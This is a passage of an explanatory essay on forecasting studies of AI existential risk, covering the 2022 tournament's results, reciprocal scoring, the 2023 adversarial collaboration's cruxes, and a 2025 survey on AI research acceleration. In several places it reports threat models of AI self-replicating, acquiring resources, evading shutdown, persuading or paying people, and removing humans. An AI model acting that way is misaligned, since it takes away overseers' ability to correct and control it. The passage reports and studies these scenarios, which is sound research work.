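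Karger described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone estimated the chance of extinction or catastrophe from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

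### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030, because they could not wait until 2100 to award prizes and a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction could not collect one. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were to the answers the others actually gave, the better the score.

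Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock explained the idea in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), shortly before the tournament. In its basic form, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If a team's median is 2%, a prediction of 3% scores better than one of 20%, and the forecasters learn the result within days. A forecaster who expects the other team to study a question carefully can do little better than study it carefully herself, so she has a reason to look for the truth.

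That incentive disappears if a forecaster expects the others to be lazy. Forecasters all score well if they write down the same round number without thinking, and so do teams that collude. The organisers have to make both strategies impractical or unattractive. Even then, a forecaster who knows that her colleagues share a mistake earns points by predicting the mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock regard reciprocal scores as an imperfect substitute for accuracy and think they should be trusted only where they have been a good guide to accuracy.

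The organisers also rewarded persuasion by paying cash prizes to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

### What the two groups forecast

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these final medians for AI as the cause:

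| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

They were closer on timelines. The experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060.

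AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about economic growth. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's economic sense requires growth of about 19% in some year, so someone who gives growth above 15% a 3% chance can give such a takeoff no more than a 3% chance before 2100. This limit does not apply to a takeoff that stays inside AI companies, or to one that ends in disaster before output has time to rise.

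In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if such a year of growth occurs by 2070. Superforecasters estimated 1% and experts 3%. Without that condition, the same respondents had estimated 0.225% and 2%, so the ratio between the groups fell from about nine to three. Much of their disagreement about extinction seems to have been about whether AI would transform the economy at all. When the condition was instead that AI could cheaply replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly, the estimates were 1% and 6%, and the ratio fell only to six. These ratios are imprecise because just over 20 experts answered and the survey used a looser definition of extinction than the tournament did.

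Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Members of the public gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. When the researchers showed the same people a list of rare events with known odds, their median fell to one in 30 million. The lower estimate is not obviously better, because in a later version without the rarest events, several people picked the lowest figure on offer. Karger said in 2024 that the team had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, whose medians might be just as sensitive to how the question is asked.

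### How far they moved

Participants disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning on the most disputed questions, according to Avital Morris, who wrote with the institute about what to try next. The organisers had expected argument to bring the groups closer together.

The two groups' forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 moved somewhat closer together. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. That cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to about 8. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' initial median, so the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further.

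Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful because the participants spent months arguing in teams. News about growing attention to AI safety may also have reassured the experts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

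Several participants replied to the announcement with their own explanations. One had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A second often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, found other people's notes hasty and hard to read, and never connected with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

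Karger followed the discussions as they happened and saw some of them make no progress. An expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other threads, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised the forecast.

In the organisers' journal paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a result. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Both patterns fit this psychological explanation, but the first would also appear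 without any bias among people whose models of AI differ only about what very powerful systems will do.

### Too many questions

The best-known criticism came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 33%. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander (2023) wrote that he thought many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He considered a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, too little for even a smart person to absorb them. He did not think the participants were stupid or badly paid. In his view, both groups had used historical data sensibly and reached similar answers where good data existed, as on natural pandemics.

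He drew on an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey had noticed nobody on his teams with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions and encouraged them to attempt more. McCluskey would rather have ignored most of the questions and argued about a few cruxes. One was the takeoff question of how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, which the tournament did not include.

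Many of the superforecasters McCluskey met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier waves that had ended in disappointment. His main success was with someone who thought nobody knew how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the problem began to look solvable. But he suspected the same person had similar doubts that never came up.

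The criticism is plausible, but the institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants. It also contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most did not want to revise their estimates. This evidence against the criticism is not decisive, since active participants also had to divide their time among many questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes Alexander's objection as one of the hypotheses that their follow-up study was designed to test. In that study, a smaller group worked on AI risk alone.

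After reading the results, Alexander moved his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He joked that he was following the participants' example by refusing to move it further.

### The accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Three concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth concerned the Olympiad gold that AI systems won in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

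| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The experts gave an 8.6% chance of it happening by 2025, close to the 8% that Christiano had given in his bet with Yudkowsky.

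Outside AI, both groups often overestimated technological progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time it made them less accurate.

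The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups across all 38 questions. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

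### Whom to trust about 2100

The AI results alone favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the four ratios in the table can be multiplied to give about 65, or six bits in the units of the Olympiad bet, and an observer who had trusted the groups equally would now favour the experts' model of AI by 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is somewhere between two and four.

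More accurate forecasts of benchmarks may also be weak evidence of better judgment about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their long-term forecasts, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried. It concludes that short-term accuracy is so far limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe. This is a fair reading of the data, but the resolved questions covered topics from bioweapons to energy prices, and combining them might hide a link between accuracy about AI and views of its risks.

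Karger had expected an unclear result. In 2024 he said that people with very different views of AI risk had made similar short-run forecasts, so there would be few chances to learn from events who was right. He saw reasons to trust either group. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy in ordinary times, but if AI is changing quickly, only people at the frontier may understand it well enough to forecast it. He also warned that the truth might not lie between the two groups' views.

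Reciprocal scores seem to favour the superforecasters. Hadshar reports that people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They belong to a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Someone who assumes that others think much as she does will score badly if her view is unusual, even if it is right.

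Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He suspected that some of the most worried experts had also stayed away, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the dangers.

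The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would therefore favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

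## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

After the tournament, it was unclear whether the two sides truly disagreed or had just never argued properly. In April and May 2023, Karger, Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out by having 22 people focus only on AI for eight weeks. The participants forecast the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of their main disagreements was about how fast AI would rise beyond human ability.

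Rosenberg and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2024, defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. In such a collapse, the population would stay below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. (The journal *Risk Analysis* carried a version of the study in 2025.)

### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited people who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted 11 people likely to put it above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely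 for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Both groups then debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The researchers moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and intervened on the forum when exchanges became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk.

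The collaboration was much closer to what the tournament's critics had asked for. Participants could be paid for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer without pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
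|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so which way they moved as a group is unclear.

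Even the concerned group's change may have had little to do with the discussions. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react to it. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited policy responses. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because they now thought a slowdown in AI research was more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it, and one gave no reason. Only the point about other species seems much like something a person might learn from an opponent. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without taking part.

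Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the two sides stayed so far apart. The participants might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might have disagreed about what would happen by 2030, or about what would happen in the longer term. Or they might have had different worldviews, of which their views on AI were only one part.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

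At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, that the case for concern is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably manage to control dangerous AI. The concerned participants gave almost the same list when asked for the best sceptical arguments.

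The sceptics described the concerned group's arguments nearly as well. They cited the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives for companies to be careless. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that they had left out the concerned group's top argument, that humanity's survival also requires many things to go right. Sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to cite the need for caution about extreme dangers, even improbable ones.

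Rosenberg and colleagues say in their summary that this is moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from poor engagement, but in their conclusion they call it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarise an argument accurately without having thought hard about whether it is true. The researchers also accept that a deeper understanding might take longer, and some participants said that the other side had misunderstood them.

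A survey of AI experts seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. Only 21% said they knew this hypothesis well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it.

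The better people knew the term, the less likely they were to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises.

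The survey only weakly supports that suggestion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to learn the vocabulary. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and were much more concerned than the others, so they could account for a good part of the correlation.

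Field also tested more directly whether arguments change minds by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the changes were too small to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

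Soares's Harvard audience did change their views in 2026, especially the people who had heard least about the subject. The sceptics in the 2023 study were already familiar with AI risk. They had discussed it for months in the tournament, and then spent a median of 80 more hours on it without becoming noticeably more worried. Unfamiliarity may explain why some AI experts are unconcerned, but it is a poor explanation for the views of these 11 people.

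### Measuring what a crux is worth

The other explanations concern what the two sides expected to happen. The researchers used cruxes to test the explanation about short-term expectations. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The most promising became 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these figures to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

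They ranked the questions by two measures. *Value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to improve their forecast on the main question. In one of the researchers' examples, a concerned participant puts catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates average out to the present one, as they should:

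0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The next step is to measure how far each new estimate, *q*, is from the old one, *p*. The researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If *q* is right, this is how much better a forecaster can expect to score by giving *q* instead of *p*, under logarithmic scoring like that in the Olympiad bet. The value of information is the average of the two divergences, weighted by the probability of each answer. With logarithms to base 2, it comes to:

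0.2 × D(0.062, 0.25) + 0.8 × D(0.297, 0.25) = 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.042 bits

An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would give the same person 0.81 bits of information, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. At least half of the concerned participants had a crux this useful to them, and the median sceptic's best crux was about 10% as informative as an oracle.

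A question is not useful to someone if neither answer would change their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the data and code for the study, gives the example of a sceptic known as Eve, who put the probability of catastrophe at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks, but would have kept the 3% forecast whether or not they occurred.

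*Value of discrimination* measures whether the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates closer together. The researchers calculate how much each person would gain, in expected score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. They do this for the present estimates and for the estimates the two would hold after each possible answer. The measure is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one, which widens the disagreement on average.

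Suppose Alice puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030, and at less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether that transformation will happen, which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Whether it happens is a nearly perfect convergent crux, because either answer would remove almost all of their disagreement about extinction.

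### The best crux the participants found

The strongest real crux asked about dangerous capabilities. Would METR, or a group like it, conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory? The researchers ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant by how much this question would reduce their disagreement. The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases):

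| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To average the last two gaps, the researchers needed a single probability for the finding, so they used the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, so the mean is √(0.176 × 0.460) ≈ 0.285, a probability of about 22.2%.

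Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48. That figure is 22.7 reduced by 5.35%, which is how much the disagreement shrinks on their logarithmic measure. Averaging the gaps directly gives a slightly smaller reduction:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

By either calculation, the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would remove only about one percentage point of the gap.

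Even that point depends on whose probability is used in the average. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 ≈ 22.7, the same as the current gap. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. So Yael does not expect the question to narrow the gap, but Blake expects it to do so by lowering Yael's estimate.

As with double crux, two people who gave the finding the same probability could not expect the answer to narrow their gap in percentage points. The researchers' formula gives the same result, because the divergence between two averages is never larger than the average of the divergences. Their expected disagreement would therefore stay the same or grow.

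Answering the question would reduce disagreement more between people who differ more about the likely answer. Flint, a sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. Answering it would remove 23% of their disagreement on the logarithmic measure.

But assigning different probabilities to a crux does not guarantee that two people's views will converge. Another question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their own estimates of AI risk by 2030. Riley gave this a 20% chance, and would lower a 30% estimate of AI risk to 15% if it happened or raise it to about 34% if it did not. Claire, a sceptic, gave it a 1% chance and would keep her risk estimate at 0.0000001% either way. Their pooled probability for this good news is about 5%, so Riley will probably become more worried, and the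 expected gap between their estimates grows from 30 percentage points to about 33. A crux tends to bring people together when the less worried person thinks bad news is less likely than the other person does, and to push them apart when the less worried person thinks good news is less likely.

### What the answers by 2030 could settle

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, they should have agreed about the risk once they assumed that a particular event had happened. Mostly they did not. These are the groups' median answers to some of the questions:

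| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Chance of event: sceptics | Chance of event: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The computing power needed for a top result in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 15% | 0.30% | 32% |
| Unasked, an AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
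| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% | 43% | 0.50% | 26% |

The questions about computing power and about AI writing AI software come closest to testing whether a software intelligence explosion has begun. Both groups thought that such a sudden gain in efficiency would probably mean AI was improving itself. The median sceptic would still raise the risk of catastrophe only to 0.30%. On the logarithmic measure, each of these questions would remove less than 2% of the median pair's disagreement. Two people could agree that AI had started to improve itself and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred.

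The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, since that alone would put the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1%. Much of the expected convergence therefore comes from events not happening. If nobody finds the dangerous capabilities by 2030, the median concerned participant would fall from 25% to about 23%.

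Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their estimate at all after learning whether US growth had averaged 4% a year, whether AI had written published review articles and best-selling apps, or whether the government had made companies test AI systems before release. Some of the questions may just have been badly worded. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, for example, but neither was interested in a question about published demonstrations of it, and one participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce.

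Wording may be a problem even for the best crux. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found its terms confusing. The reader noted that a leading model needs specialised hardware, so meeting one of the conditions could take the equivalent of a team of engineers and would be much harder than meeting the others. The researchers also point out that people may imagine different events when they read the same question. If they read that an AI has evaded shutdown, a concerned participant may picture it defying a government, and a sceptic may picture a technicality. They would then seem to disagree about what the event implies, when they were picturing different events.

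Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the short-term questions they tried do not explain most of the disagreement. They leave open whether better questions exist. They also never asked about combinations of surprises, so they leave open whether several together would have more effect.

### The next thousand years

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The medians for at least one of these happening in each period were:

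| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The medians for the separate periods do not add up to these totals because different people gave the median answers. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Several sceptics said they found the risk worryingly high, and one considered even 1% a high risk.

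Part of this agreement comes from counting very different outcomes together. The median probability that AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics, a 600-fold difference. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. So the sceptics' low forecasts do not depend mainly on a belief that a few people would survive.

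Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

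This is partly a disagreement about takeoff. The typical sceptic expects powerful AI this century and then at least 350 years before it takes over from humans. The sceptics' reasons resemble the doubts about explosive growth that researchers still had in 2025. Some important tasks may continue to need people, as driving has. Robots may improve more slowly than software, useful training data may run out, and companies may decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. Concerned participants answered that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research, and that an AI could act without robots, through computers or by persuading and paying people.

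Displacement is not the same as superintelligence, however, and some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad. The two sides also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. The concerned participants thought that many different goals would lead it to remove humans, either because they posed a threat or as a side effect of taking resources. Sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no strong reason to expect them.

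On the question about economic growth, participants disagreed about both the speed of AI's rise and its consequences. Every sceptic put the chance of annual growth above 15% by 2070 at 11.2% or lower, while everyone in the concerned group put it at 15% or higher. In the concerned group, six people thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, because it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI, and five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. Among the sceptics, two thought it would make catastrophe less likely, five thought more likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Learning whether the growth happened would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5% on the logarithmic measure.

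### What each side counts as evidence

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. For the sceptics, the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves. The sceptics thought of technologies that had spread slowly and of past scares that came to nothing, such as the Y2K bug. The concerned thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

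A concerned participant known as Teshi noticed that the two groups calculated the risk from opposite starting points. Sceptics listed the steps that would have to happen for humanity to go extinct and multiplied their probabilities. The concerned group did the same with the steps needed for humanity to survive. If each list had four independent steps with a 50% chance each, the sceptics' method would give a 6% risk of extinction and the concerned group's method a 94% risk. Both methods are valid in principle, but each gives a misleading answer if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

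The two sides also trusted different people. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI by 2030, and for the concerned it was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly expected that if someone whose reasoning they trusted changed their mind, there would be new evidence that would convince them too, rather than planning to defer to their peers.

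The researchers infer that the disagreement goes beyond facts about AI, since people who differed only about such facts would change their minds on learning new ones. But they acknowledge that eight weeks of discussion supplied little new evidence about AI. Without such evidence, people with different priors would still disagree even if they reasoned the same way about everything else. The worldview explanation has the weakest support of the four. It rests mainly on the researchers' reading of the discussions, and they did not attempt a detailed analysis.

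Field's survey found something similar among AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw it as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. These beliefs clustered together, but all were about AI, so the survey cannot show whether they belong to a wider outlook.

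In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this might be special pleading, unless the same people also trusted such arguments on other subjects. The institute lists this question among those it would like to study.

Another reader thought that the burden of proof might explain the difference. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and no technology has killed everyone, so sceptics can point to history. Anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, and that takes an argument with several steps. On this view, the concerned group's style of argument comes from the position they are defending, so it is not evidence of how they think in general.

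A third participant accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned side. The participant said that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that if this one failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records, that was strong evidence against it. The participant added that AI safety researchers have a personal reason to believe the argument, because if it is true, their work is among the most important in history.

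That is a fair reason for the concerned participants to lower their confidence, though probably not to near 0.12%. The superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and they had predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than the experts. Teshi's observation also shows that an argument's length is a poor guide to its strength, since the sceptics' prediction that humanity will remain safe can be broken into many steps too.

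### How the design may have shaped the result

The researchers selected people for their disagreement, so the gap between 0.1% and 25% doesn't measure how far experts in general disagree. They also had no reason to invite people with estimates between 1% and 10%, who might have been the most willing to move in either direction. Seeking able representatives of two opposing views makes sense for finding cruxes. But people on the same side often disagreed about how a crux would affect the risk, so the study may have included many positions instead of two.

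The median sceptic worked more than twice as long as the median concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics had extra reading and question sessions and chose to spend more time on their forecasts. They suggest that the sceptics may have been more conscientious, since they were also better at meeting deadlines. Despite the extra time, the sceptics changed their views no more than the concerned participants did, which suggests that time alone does not change minds.

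A more serious imbalance was in what each side read and heard. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group, suggested reading for the sceptics, and took part in the question sessions. The researchers wanted to answer the complaint that nobody in the tournament could make a compelling case for AI risk, and this arrangement did so. But the concerned group had no matching programme of reading and talks by scientists who doubt the risk. The study therefore tested more thoroughly whether a good case for concern would sway the sceptics than whether a good case for doubt would sway the concerned group.

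The calculations about cruxes also depend on people being able to predict how they would react to future events, and there were signs that they could not. The researchers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, which meant that the disasters would lower their estimate of the risk instead. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

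Concerned participants often said new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

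## Forecasts of AI research acceleration given the same test results

The participants in the 2023 study could not find a question resolving by 2030 that would bring their forecasts of catastrophe together. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute had more success with forecasts of the speed of AI progress. They surveyed eight people experienced in forecasting AI (the experts) and ten superforecasters. Each gave the probability of a sharp acceleration, both unconditionally and assuming that AI had achieved particular results in tests of research ability. This is closer to a takeoff probability than anything in the tournament or the 2023 study, although it also partly concerns timelines because the question has a deadline.

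### What a threefold acceleration means

The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute measures computing power and algorithmic efficiency together. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

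Fitting six years of growth into two means progressing three times as fast, so a year's worth of progress takes four months. But the yearly growth factor rises much more than threefold. If effective compute grew tenfold every year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold in all, and repeating that in two years would take 1,000-fold growth each year.

METR defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which the older model's developers would have to increase their computing power to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt their algorithms to the increase. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. Earlier researchers often compared how well models predict text, but that misses improvements from later stages of training, such as those that produced reasoning models. No single benchmark can fairly compare models of very different ability either.

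METR therefore specified a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. If the panel judged an old-style model with 100 times the computing power to be worth as much as the new one, effective compute would have grown 100-fold. The panel makes the question meaningful across large gaps in ability, but two forecasters could agree about everything that happens before 2029 and still expect the panel to reach different verdicts.

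### The result that brought the groups together

These were the median probabilities of a threefold acceleration:

| Supposition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

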